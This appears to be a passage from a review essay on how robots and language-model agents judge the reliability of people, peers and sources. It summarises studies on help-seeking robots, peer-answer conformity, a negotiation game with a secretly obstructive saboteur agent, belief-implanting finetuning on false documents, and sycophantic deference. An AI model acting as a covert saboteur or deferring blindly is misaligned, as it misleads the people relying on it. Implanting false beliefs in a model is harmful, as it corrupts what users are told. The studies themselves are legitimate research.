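Availability in this model does not distinguish between a person who is out, one who is busy and one who dislikes robots. The model also assumes no penalty for asking when no answer comes, so nothing discourages the robot from knocking on the same door repeatedly.

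Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, separated some of these factors for CoBot, a wheeled robot without arms that needs someone to press the lift buttons. Their planner gives each office worker a probability of being in (α), a probability of being willing to help (*w*) and a level of expertise (*e*), which is the probability that the help succeeds. Slightly simplified, the expected cost of trying an office is

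cost = travel + α × [interruption + *w* × (walk to the lift + (1 − *e*) × failure) + (1 − *w*) × failure] + (1 − α) × failure.

Suppose an interruption counts as 1 minute and a failed attempt as 10, and two office workers are each willing to help 80% of the time and succeed 90% of the time. The first is one minute away but in only 30% of the time, so the expected total for trying her is 9.4 minutes. The second is two minutes away and in 90% of the time, which brings his total to 7.9 minutes, so CoBot should go to him. If he could work the lift only half the time, his total would rise to 10.7 minutes and CoBot should try her first. A reliability estimate is therefore most useful for people who are usually in and usually agree to help, since others will seldom get as far as attempting the task.

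Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed 50 people about imagined requests to find out what affects their willingness to help a robot. Willingness depended significantly on whether the person was in a meeting, how recently the robot had last asked and how often it had asked that week. People were also less willing to help again after an unnecessary request. If they had walked to the lift and found nobody else there, 69% said they would accept another request within eight hours, but only 47% would if somebody who could have helped had turned up in the meantime. These are people's predictions about themselves, and they may be less willing to help in practice.

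Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, measured how often people help a robot, though in a virtual office. Each of 140 participants played a computer technician who had to reach a series of rooms on time, while a delivery robot sometimes asked to be led to its destination. People ignored 45% of the robot's 1,260 requests, declined 21%, and led the robot to the right room in 29%. In another 4%, they helped inaccurately or agreed by mistake.

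The researchers fitted a model in which the chance of getting help depends on a person's lasting helpfulness, on how busy that person is and on how often the robot has been asking:

A robot can estimate the probability that a person will help it with a logistic model, P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = *h* + c₁ + c₂ × busyness + c₃ × busyness × frequency of asking. The last term lets the effect of busyness vary with how often the robot asks for help.

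The number *h* is specific to each person, and the robot has to infer it. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the same for everyone and come from the data. People helped much less when they were busy. Frequent requests had no significant effect when people were free, but the busier they were, the more such requests reduced their willingness to help. Individuals also varied widely. Some helped only when they had nothing else to do, while others helped even at the risk of being late.

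A robot can judge a person's willingness to help more accurately if it considers whether they were busy when they refused. Suppose half of all colleagues are obliging and help 80% of the time when free and 30% when busy. The rest help 30% of the time when free and 5% when busy. If a new colleague refuses during a break, the probability that she is obliging falls from 50% to 22%. If she refuses while rushing to a meeting, it falls only to 42%. A robot that simply counted refusals would treat the two alike and might stop asking someone who is merely busy in the mornings.

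In a further study with people, Nanavati and colleagues compared robots that used the full model with robots whose models left out either the person or the circumstances. The full model performed about 1.5 times as well as either alternative, and its robot received more help while making fewer requests. This is better evidence for modelling people individually than the results from simulated helpers, because the participants behaved as they pleased. But they had no reason to mislead the robot, and the model counts inaccurate help simply as a failure to help.

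### Working on the same object

When a robot and a person build something together, misjudging the person's reliability can spoil the work of both. In *The collaborative mind*, Vinanzi, Cangelosi and Goerick (2021) designed a game in which a person and a robot arm put four coloured blocks in a row. The rule is to take the blocks from alternate sides of a table. The robot watches the person's posture and gaze to predict which row they intend to build. If it trusts the person, it hands over the blocks it expects them to need. If it doesn't trust them and the row already breaks the rule, it takes over and rebuilds the row.

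The robot trusts a partner as long as the partner's record has at least as many good episodes as bad ones. A Covid lockdown prevented tests with people, so the researchers simulated the robot and seven human partners, most of whom started with a record of four good episodes. The table compares the share of correctly finished rows with that of an earlier robot that predicted intentions but never corrected anyone.

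| Simulated partner, 100 games each | Without trust | With trust |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0% | 97% |
| Right for 50 games, then wrong for 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong for 50 games, then right for 50 | 50% | 97% |
| Right half the time, at random | 50% | 66% |
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| Right 20% of the time | 20% | 95% |
| Right 80% of the time, distrusted at first | 80% | 81% |

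The success rate rose by 33 percentage points on average. Most of that gain comes from partners who almost always fail, and it would be much smaller with normally competent partners. The success rate did not improve with the partner who was right 80% of the time, because the robot never came to distrust him and so never corrected his mistakes.

The comparison also makes gains from checking look like gains from trust. The robot can see when a row breaks the rule, but it ignores the mistake if it trusts the person who made it. A robot that corrected every visible mistake would probably have done better with all seven partners. Trust is useful when checking has a downside, such as taking up the robot's time or annoying a colleague who dislikes being supervised. The game didn't penalize checking, so it couldn't show that benefit.

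A robot that never forgets can keep trusting a partner who has become unreliable. The robot still trusted the partner who was right for 50 games and then always wrong, because its record after the last game was 54 good episodes and 50 bad. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, which gives older episodes less weight, recent failures would have outweighed the earlier successes after 7 mistakes, and the robot could have rescued the remaining 43 games. The partner's decline followed a fixed script, and the researchers counted deliberate and accidental failures alike, so this tested adaptation rather than resistance to deceit.

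### From one task to another

Suppose a colleague has done 20 jobs for the robot without a mistake, four of each of five kinds. If the robot pools all the jobs, the beta formula puts her chance of success at 21/22, or 0.95, on any job. If it keeps a separate record for each kind, the estimate is 5/6, or 0.83, for the five familiar kinds and 1/2 for a sixth she hasn't tried. The estimates differ because a robot that pools the jobs counts success at one kind as evidence about every other kind, while a robot that keeps separate records doesn't.

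In 2021, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues proposed an approach between these. Their model describes a task by the capabilities it requires and a person by estimates of how much of each capability they have. Trust is the probability that the person's capabilities are enough for the task. In a simplified example where strength is the only capability, a colleague has carried a 12 kg box without difficulty but failed with a 20 kg one. If her limit is equally likely to be anywhere between those weights, the robot can estimate the chance that she can carry a box it hasn't seen her try.

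| Weight of the box | Probability that she can carry it | Beta estimate from one success and one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 100% | 50% |
| 15 kg | 63% | 50% |
| 18 kg | 25% | 50% |
| 25 kg | 0% | 50% |

The robot can use these probabilities to divide the work. If the robot itself drops three in ten boxes, regardless of weight, it should give her the 10 kg box and carry the 15 kg one.

Someone has to list the relevant capabilities for the method and say how much of each a task requires, which is easier for lifting a box than for calming an angry customer. When a task needs two capabilities, the cause of a failure can be ambiguous. If the colleague puts a heavy box on the wrong shelf, the robot has to decide whether the box was too heavy for her to carry further or she misread the label. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues used only simulations to test the part of the model that covers the robot's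 trust in people.

A more basic limit is that an able person may be unwilling, which mattered in the supermarket study by Centeio Jorge and colleagues and in the virtual office. Strength probably carries over from one box to another, but willingness depends partly on what else the person has to do that day. A robot would need to estimate ability and willingness separately and multiply the estimates.

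The robot experiments give very little direct evidence on how far trust carries over from one task to another. The iCub came closest, since it learned who was reliable from how informants named familiar objects and applied this to new ones, but the task was naming in both cases. Patacchiola's design also gives each informant a single reputation, so the robot had to carry it over. Pepper met its informants only in the sticker game, and the virtual delivery robot only asked people to lead the way. Vanderbilt and colleagues asked children how a helper or tricker would behave in a different situation, but the robot versions of the experiment left that question out, and the robots predicted only the next suggestion in the same game.

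Until somebody tests this, a robot has more reason to carry over its estimate of a person's specific skill to a new task than its estimate of their honesty. The people who misled Pepper did so because an experimenter had asked them to, and any of them might have given it correct directions to the lift soon afterwards.

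## Can language model agents learn from experience which other agents to trust?

A language model agent uses a language model to read text and decide what to say or do next. The model keeps no tally of good and bad outcomes, so the agent usually receives its interaction history as more text. Suppose an agent answers questions alongside several others, its peers. Its input might list five earlier questions with everyone's answers, then a new question with its peers' answers. The agent could use the record to work out who was usually right and weigh the new answers accordingly, or it could ignore the record and pick whichever new answer looks best.

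### Two diagnostic tests

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, started with a simple case of two peers, one who had answered all five earlier questions correctly and one who had got them all wrong. The agent was one of two small language models, each with about three billion parameters. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers. During training, the peer with the good record was always right about the new question too.

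They then changed the peers' behaviour in two ways. In one test, the peer with the good record was wrong and the other was right, so a model that always followed the better record would drop from 100% to 0% accuracy. In the other test, both peers were wrong, which shows whether the model can still solve the problem itself. The table gives the results for one of the models, Qwen 2.5-3B, on maths problems.

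| | Peers give only answers | Peers also show their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Peers behave as before | 73% | 86% |
| Peers swapped | 62% | 81% |
| Both peers wrong | 5% | 49% |

The swap made little difference, changing accuracy by between −11 and +8 points across both models and both maths and programming problems. The models mostly judged the new answers and made little use of the record. The maths percentages are consistent with a test of only 37 problems, so the fall from 73% to 62% would be a difference of four problems.

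The model did far worse when both peers were wrong. It solved 5% of the problems, compared with 65% when the same model was trained without peers. Zhou and colleagues call this blind conformity. Their training probably encouraged it, because one of the two peer answers had always been right. The model could earn its reward by choosing between them, so it had little reason to solve the problem.

### Judging the peers first

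The researchers' remedy splits the work into two stages. First, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of its peers. Then it sees the profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. The model writes the profile before it sees the new answers, so an attractive answer can't influence the profile. When peers gave only answers, the split raised accuracy on the programming problems from 50% to 76% for one small model and from 38% to 64% for the other, even without training.

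Training the two stages with a reward for the final answer alone brought Qwen 2.5-3B to only 77% accuracy on the same problems, against 76% for one-stage training. The researchers therefore added a reward for the first stage. The model had to end its profile by naming the most trustworthy peer, and it received 1 if the name was right and 0 if not. Accuracy rose to 89%, and to 100% when the peers also showed their reasoning. In one-stage training, the same reward lowered accuracy from 76% to 55%. Zhou and colleagues found that the model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers instead of from the record.

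The next experiments used four peers and eight stronger models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. In the adversarial version, one peer always argued for the right answer and the other three argued persuasively for wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90% on GPQA without the history and 100% with the two-stage method. The small Qwen 3-4B went from 79% to 90% on MMLU-Pro, while a model about eight times its size scored 81% without the history.

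The gains were less consistent when the four peers were ordinary models answering as well as they could. Gemini 3 Flash's score on the 40-question GPQA test fell from 92.5% to 85%, a drop of three questions, when it had to name the best peer. That peer was another copy of Gemini 3 Flash, so its answers added little new information.

The baseline in these larger tests had no history, so the gains combine the effects of having the history and of using two stages. Only the tests on the small models compare one stage with two using the same history. The adversarial task is also easy in one respect, since an agent can score 100% by finding the peer who is never wrong and copying its answers.

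A model still needs some knowledge of its own to identify the reliable peer. The paper's sample history lists the earlier questions and everyone's answers but doesn't mark which answers were right. The model must check them against what it already knows, as the iCub robot did when it judged people by how they named familiar objects. The trained Qwen 3-4B picked out the reliable peer at least 97% of the time on MMLU-Pro, but only about half the time on the harder GPQA, where guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. A weak model therefore has more trouble learning whom to trust on the subjects where it most needs help.

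### When the trusted peer is wrong

Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap test on models that used the two-stage method, and this time the record strongly affected accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.5% on GPQA when the trusted peer was right and 35% when the peers swapped. It scores 90% on its own, so trusting the record after the swap lowered its accuracy by more than half. GPT-5-mini fell only from 85% to 75%, which suggests it checked the trusted peer's answer more carefully.

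Gemini relied on its peers more than the evidence justified. After a peer gives five right answers in five, the beta formula estimates its reliability at 6/7, or 0.86, which is below Gemini's own 0.90. If their errors are independent, the chance that the peer is right and Gemini wrong is 0.86 × 0.10 = 0.086, while the chance of the reverse is 0.14 × 0.90 = 0.13. Gemini should therefore usually keep its own answer when the two disagree. Qwen 3-8B, which gets only 52.5% right alone, should nearly always switch, because the same calculation gives a 0.41 chance that only the peer is right and a 0.08 chance that only Qwen is.

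An agent therefore needs to estimate its own reliability as well as its peers'. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) had already introduced a benchmark that varies both the model's confidence and its peers' trustworthiness. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) uses verified past answers to estimate the reliability of both the central model and its advisers. In a simpler fix, Zhou and colleagues also showed the model its own independent reasoning before it decided. When all the peers were wrong, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's GPQA score from 35% to 55%. The model had scored 72.5% without any history, so the fix recovered only about half of what the two-stage method had lost.

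### Negotiating with a hidden saboteur

Choosing an answer is a simple use of trust, because the agent can copy the peer it trusts most. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied a harder use, in which five agents negotiate a project such as a network of delivery hubs. A deal settles five issues with four options each, and it passes if at least four agents accept it. Each agent has private scores for the options and needs a minimum total. One agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail but must appear to be an ordinary party.

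The same five agents play 20 games of up to 15 rounds each. Between games, each agent keeps only a private trust score from 0 to 1 for each of the others, with no transcripts. In every game, 7 to 10 possible deals would satisfy all four honest agents, who could pass any of them without the saboteur's vote.

After each game, the agents update their scores in one of three ways.

- **Beta reputation system.** The language model counts good and bad acts by each party. Accepting an offer that meets one's own stated conditions is good, while raising a new, unexplained objection once the old one has been met is bad. Ordinary code turns the counts into shares, so that each game adds one unit of evidence, and applies the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Three good acts and one bad in the first game become 0.75 and 0.25, and the trust score is 1.75/3, or 0.58.
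- **Rubric.** The model scores each party on five measures. They include how often its vote helped to sink a deal that narrowly failed, and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. The model chooses weights for the measures, combines them into an obstruction score and calculates the new trust as 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × (1 − obstruction).
- **Free judgement.** The model rates each party by whatever criteria it likes, then applies the same update.

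Sarker and colleagues counted a detection whenever an honest agent gave the saboteur a lower score than it gave anyone else. Random scoring would produce a detection a quarter of the time. The table shows the average detection rates over the 20 games for the two models they studied most closely, when two of the honest agents were hard bargainers. The ranges cover agents with and without instructions on how to use trust. The range for the beta system also combines both models.

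| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation system | 90–95% | 90–95% |
| Rubric | 74–77% | 96–97% |
| Free judgement | 98% | 75–89% |

The beta system was never the best method, but it was the only one that worked well for both models. This advantage doesn't extend to every model. With a version of Grok 4.1 Fast that doesn't reason before answering, the beta system detected the saboteur in 74–82% of assessments, compared with 93–97% for free judgement.

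Detection also measures only the order of the scores. Under the beta system, every party started at 0.5. Honest parties rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. The agents had reported far less bad conduct by the saboteur than good conduct by the others. An agent that avoided only parties scoring well below the starting score would have had little reason to avoid the saboteur.

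### From trust to agreement

Accurate scores alone did not lead to more deals. When agents received their scores and a short definition of trust, no combination of model, method and setting raised the agreement rate significantly above that of agents with no scores.

Other agents were also told that a tolerable deal backed by trusted parties is probably close to the best available, and that a distrusted party who keeps blocking may never vote yes. Since a deal can pass with no more than one rejection, they were to concentrate on satisfying everyone else. With these instructions, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than with no scores. In the games with one hard bargainer, the beta system and free judgement also each raised the honest agents' average gain above their minimum by more than 40%.

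The instructions contain sound tactical advice that might have helped regardless of the scores. Control runs therefore kept the instructions but fixed every score at 0.5 or drew the scores at random. The results for Grok with one hard bargainer were as follows.

| Scores given to the agents | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| None, and no instructions | 45.5% |
| All fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
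| Random | 55.5% |
| Learned with the rubric | 58.0% |
| Learned with the beta system or free judgement | 68.5% |

Scores learned from experience did better than fixed scores in all twelve comparisons across models, methods and settings, and better than random scores in eleven. So the information in the scores mattered. How much it contributed is less clear, because in this table random scores also came with a 10-point gain, compared with 23 points for learned scores. The 10-point gain could be due to chance, since its margin of error includes zero.

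### The trust-agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues define the **trust-agreement gap** as the agreement that a model loses by not using its trust scores as well as it could:

gap = highest agreement rate the model could reach with the same scores − its actual agreement rate.

The highest rate covers every possible instruction to the model, so nobody can calculate it exactly. But the gap must be at least as large as the improvement from any one instruction. To find such a minimum, the researchers took the scores that agents had formed without instructions and gave them to agents that had the instructions.

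In the games with one hard bargainer, Grok agents using beta scores without instructions reached a deal 35.5% of the time. With the same scores and the instructions, they reached one 66% of the time. The gap is therefore at least

66.0 − 35.5 = 30.5 points.

Of the original games, 64.5% had failed, so better use of the same scores would have avoided at least 47% of the failures (30.5/64.5). When the agents also formed their scores under the instructions, the success rate rose only to 68.5%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from using the scores differently rather than from making them more accurate.

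Many failed games included an honest proposal that would have satisfied all four honest agents, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. The agents' private reasoning shows that this bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but noticed in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's certain rejection made its own vote decisive. The trust score was a sound estimate of what another party would do, but the agent didn't work out what this meant for its own choice. The delivery robot could do that with a line of arithmetic comparing a gain and a loss, whereas an agent in a negotiation has to reason about votes.

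Some of the stubbornness came from the experiment itself, because the researchers had told the hard bargainers to reject barely acceptable deals until they had strong reason to think the others would offer no more. The additional instructions partly told them when to stop rejecting such deals.

The gap is also clear for only one model in one setting. With two hard bargainers, the minimum for Grok was between 3.5 and 8 points and could have been due to chance. Gemini did not gain significantly from the instructions, although it often formed more accurate scores. It ignored or overrode its trust in most of its decisive rejections. Two other models that reason before answering, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, already reached deals in about 95% of games without trust scores, so they had almost no room to improve.

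### Explicit and implicit trust

An agent's trust in its peers is implicit when it reads the history of past interactions and answers directly, so that any judgement of them shows only in its choices. Trust is explicit when the agent first writes down its judgement, as a profile or a number, and then uses it to answer. Developers can inspect and correct an explicit estimate, as they can with the delivery robot's.

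The evidence that explicit trust works better comes mainly from Zhou and colleagues, whose small models used the same history more effectively in two stages than in one. The negotiation experiment doesn't test this, because its agents without trust scores had no memory of earlier games. It does show that a model can have an accurate explicit estimate and still use it poorly.

One way round this is to let a fixed rule act on the estimate. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep a record for each peer outside the model's text input. After each question the system learns whether the peer was right, and the record yields a score for the next question:

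score = sum over past questions of (outcome × similarity² × fading).

The outcome is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Similarity compares the past question with the new one, and fading works like a forgetting factor. A success on a question with a similarity of 0.5 counts a quarter as much as one on an identical question. The method therefore falls between pooling all tasks and keeping a separate record for each kind of task.

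The rule of taking the answer from the peer with the highest score was right 60.7% of the time across six sets of questions unlike those used in training, compared with 59.1% for a majority vote and 57.5% for the best single peer. When the central model instead judged the answers using the record, the two strongest models did slightly better than the rule (up to 61.3%) and the weaker ones slightly worse. A rule like this suits a choice between answers, but it would be much harder to write one for a vote in a negotiation.

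Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, compared a rule with a model's own choice more directly. Six agents each received one passage, and only two of the passages helped answer the question. In each of three rounds, every agent read one agent's previous answer and could revise its own. With the model Qwen3-32B, a statistical rule that favoured peers whose answers had led to good revisions, with a bonus for peers with little data, gave a final score of 0.29. Random choice gave 0.27. When the model saw the peers' statistics and chose for itself, the score was 0.25. When another model, Gemma-4-31B, chose for itself, each agent picked the same peer almost every time, and the score fell between those of the rule and random choice.

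Chu and colleagues then saved what the rule had learned over 40 questions and reused it on 40 more. Agents with this memory consulted other holders of useful passages 4 to 5 percentage points more often than agents without it, but the researchers detected no improvement in the final answers. This resembles the trust-agreement gap, though the experiment may have been too small to show a benefit. Qwen agents adopted a peer's answer in only about a quarter of disagreements, so five extra consultations in a hundred would change little more than one answer per round, and the margin of error was about two points.

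### Changing roles and unknown answers

Most of these experiments gave each agent a fixed role. Zhou's reliable peer was right in every earlier round, Sarker's saboteur stayed the same for 20 games, and Chu's useful passages first stayed with the same two agents. Memory can do harm when roles change. In a further test with a smaller model, Chu and colleagues moved the useful passages to two other agents after the first 40 questions. Agents that remembered the old arrangement scored 1.5 points lower than agents with no memory, although the planned comparison with unchanged roles was inconclusive. Feng and colleagues also found that memory made four of their five central models less accurate, by 2 to 4 points, when half of the history favoured one pattern of reliability and half the opposite.

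The models were also small or have since been surpassed by newer ones. The strongest in any of these tests were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the negotiation results come mainly from two cheaper models. A more capable model might notice without being told that its vote is decisive, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

Several of these methods need someone to supply the correct answers afterwards. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they revealed the outcomes of more questions, from 5% to 100%. People depend on such feedback too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had seen the correct answers relied more on assistants with a helpful record, while those who hadn't found helpful and unhelpful assistants equally persuasive.

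Agents can sometimes learn from agreement instead. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates each model's reliability from how often models agree in pairs and in threes. Yes-or-no questions give a simple version of the idea. Suppose three models make independent errors and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The first and second will agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The first model's reliability is then

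½ × (1 + √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24)) = 0.9.

The agent has found the right figure without knowing any of the answers. It has to assume that the models are right more often than wrong, because models that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other just as often.

Independence is the more dangerous assumption, because many agents run on the same underlying model and make the same mistakes. Suppose the second and third agents are identical copies of a model that is right 70% of the time. They always agree, so the same arithmetic rates both copies at 100% and the better first agent at 66%. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes scaling down the votes of agents that share a model, so that together they count as roughly one vote. The agent must then know which of its peers are copies, and their names may not reveal it.

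## Do language models weigh a source by its reliability?

A language model encounters sources in its training data and in prompts. The training data includes text from encyclopaedias, forums and conspiracy sites, and the model may absorb some of their claims more readily than others. Later, a prompt may say that a certain newspaper or professor gives a particular answer, and the model either keeps its own answer or changes it. In this case it often has only a name, a stated accuracy or the advice itself to go on, unlike the models that built up a record of their peers over repeated rounds.

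### Trust absorbed in training

Most training text isn't labeled with its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that a model therefore has to tell sources apart mainly by style. The idea that a model might still learn which sources to believe comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023).

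Researchers finetuned (further trained) a model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of the names with random aliases. Some of the training text consisted of definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag standing for the source and "xyz" is the alias. The two main tags were random strings, so the model could know nothing about either source beforehand.

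In the first stage, the model saw definitions from both sources, along with questions and answers about the aliases. The reliable source's definitions always fit the answers, and the unreliable source's never did. For example, if the reliable source defined xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases from both sources, with no questions or answers to show which were right.

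The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model more often answered as if a definition were true when the definition came from the reliable source. The difference was small but persisted over 20 runs, and nothing in the second stage had rewarded it. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it used those from the reliable source more. The iCub robot similarly learned new words only from the speaker with a good record, but its designer had built that rule in.

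The effect was stronger in larger models and also depended on how well a tag predicted accuracy. When the tag was right about 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the mostly reliable source more than true ones from the mostly unreliable source.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains the effect by proposing that the model infers a source's reliability because that would explain the answers it has seen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are less sure. In their standard set-up, they could not detect from the model's internal activity which source had defined an alias, so the model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers. The source's reliability seems to have its effect earlier, while the model is learning the definition. If so, the model, unlike the delivery robot, has no log to reread when a trusted source turns out to be wrong. When asked directly who an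 alias was, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those from the reliable source, which remains unexplained.

Later tests used more realistic documents and found much less sensitivity to the source. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on synthetic documents that assert false facts. The models believed these facts just as strongly whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. It mattered much more that the documents were consistent and stated the false fact directly.

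Explicit warnings also do little to stop models from believing false claims. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that training a model on documents that flag a claim as false can make it believe the claim. According to an Ars Technica report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents appeared to come from a debunked conspiracy website. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres gold. With specific corrections added, such as the real winner's name, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%.

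These results don't contradict the original experiment, where the model could learn each tag's reliability by comparing about 1,000 definitions from each source with the answers. A sentence calling a website unreliable gives a model no such practice. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) supports this reading. The researchers trained models to believe whatever appeared inside a marked tag, then put unfamiliar false facts in the tag. The belief rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. A model can therefore learn to trust a channel and apply that trust to new claims in a prompt, but this training taught it to do so whether or not the claims were true.

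### A news site named in the prompt

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 models treat real sources. Each model answered questions with numerical answers, was told that a named news site had given a different figure, and then answered again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which was measured by a score that combines several published ratings. The figures attributed to the sites ranged from a third of the true value to three times it.

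The researchers measured the rank correlation between a site's reliability and how far the site moved the model's answer. A value of 1 would mean that more reliable sites always moved the model more, and 0 would mean no relationship. The overall correlation was 0.03 for reliability and 0.07 for popularity. Both are tiny, so the models nearly ignored the source. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures, but no better at favouring reliable sites. GPT-5, the newest tested, had a correlation of 0.032 for reliability.

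A model might fail to weigh sources by reliability because it doesn't know which sites are reliable, or because it doesn't use what it knows. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers had models rate each site's reliability before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models had some knowledge of which sites were reliable. How much the models changed their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.089 with the published scores. The models were therefore wrong about many sites, and they only partly followed their own ratings.

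The test is hard on the models in one respect, because the researchers assigned figures to sites at random, so a reliable site's figure was no more likely to be true than an unreliable one's. A model could therefore ignore the source and judge each figure on its merits without losing accuracy. A newspaper's general reputation is also weak evidence about a specific statistic, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984.

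### A source with a stated accuracy

A prompt can avoid the problem of reputation by stating how often a source is right. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, worked out how far an ideal reasoner would then move. Suppose a question has four options, and a source names the right one with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. If option B is right, the source names it with probability *r*. If B is wrong, the source names it with probability (1 − *r*)/3. Bayes' rule therefore says that a recommendation of B should multiply the odds on B by

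3r / (1 − r).

A source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so the multiplier is 1 and its recommendation shouldn't change the answer. The multiplier is 57 at 95% accuracy and 0.16 at 5%. At 5%, a recommendation of B should count against B, much as the deceptive doorman's directions did.

In tests that sampled their answers hundreds of times, two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards the recommended option even when the prompt said that the source was right 25% of the time, or never. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have made the recommendation multiply the odds of choosing that option by about 360 times as much. On average, the multiplier became about 4 times larger in Qwen and 1.5 times larger in Gemma.

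Attributing an answer to "my dog" multiplied its odds by at least 7, which the formula would justify for a source that is right 71% of the time. Even attributing it to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the odds by a factor of about 1.55, as if the actor were right 34% of the time. A person who mentions their dog's opinion may be hinting at their own, so some shift toward the answer would be reasonable, but this doesn't explain the response to a source that is never right. The models did move away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, so they could follow a plain denial, but they did not work out that support from a very inaccurate source is also evidence against an option.

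Larger models respond to stated accuracy more sensibly. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models questions they could answer correctly and added a source that backed a wrong option. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source. But most of the questions have ten options, so a source that is right 20% of the time still beats guessing, and the experiment doesn't show how these models would treat a source that is no better than guessing.

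A model can also seem careful about sources just because it rarely changes its answers. In a mixed set where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of those from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus adopted wrong suggestions much less often than Sonnet, but it also adopted correct ones much less often. Instructions not to defer to the user reduced both rates.

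### Impossible statistics

Sometimes a source's own message contains evidence against it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same quantity. One source disagreed with the others and backed its figure with statistics that could not be right. In one case, it reported a margin of error of ±0.03 percentage points from a survey of 2,400 customers, when the true margin would be nearly 2 points.

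When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, they questioned it in only 12% to 29% of their reasoning traces, and usually endorsed the source anyway. Adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

Pradhan and Goley measured a dissenting source's influence on a scale from 0, where the model kept to the other sources' estimate, to 1, where it adopted the dissenter's. Their figures show that a checklist naming the exact tests to apply made some models more selective, although they concluded that it produced only blanket scepticism. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. Claude Opus 4.5 also became more selective, though valid statistics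 lost more influence on it than on GPT-5.4. Two other models gave the source more weight with the checklist, whether its statistics were valid or not. Users could rarely write such a checklist, because they would need to know the error in advance.

### The same record, different claims

A source who is reliable on one subject may not be reliable on another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested how far six models extend trust across subjects. In a fictional village, two people forecast the river level for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10. Each then endorsed natural or spiritual explanations of village events, such as attributing a recurring fever to conditions in the goat pens or to spirits of the burial ground. The table shows how many points higher, on a 100-point scale, the models rated a claim's likelihood when the better forecaster endorsed it.

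| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Five models used the forecasters' records when judging claims about natural causes, but none used them much for claims about spiritual causes. The models rated spiritual claims at 7 or below before anyone endorsed them, which still left room for a difference. The beta formula puts the better forecaster's reliability at 19/22, or 0.86, and applied in full, that should raise a claim rated at 4% to about 21%. Guan also had models answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist, which raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. The gap between natural and spiritual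 claims remained for four of the five models and closed for Qwen.

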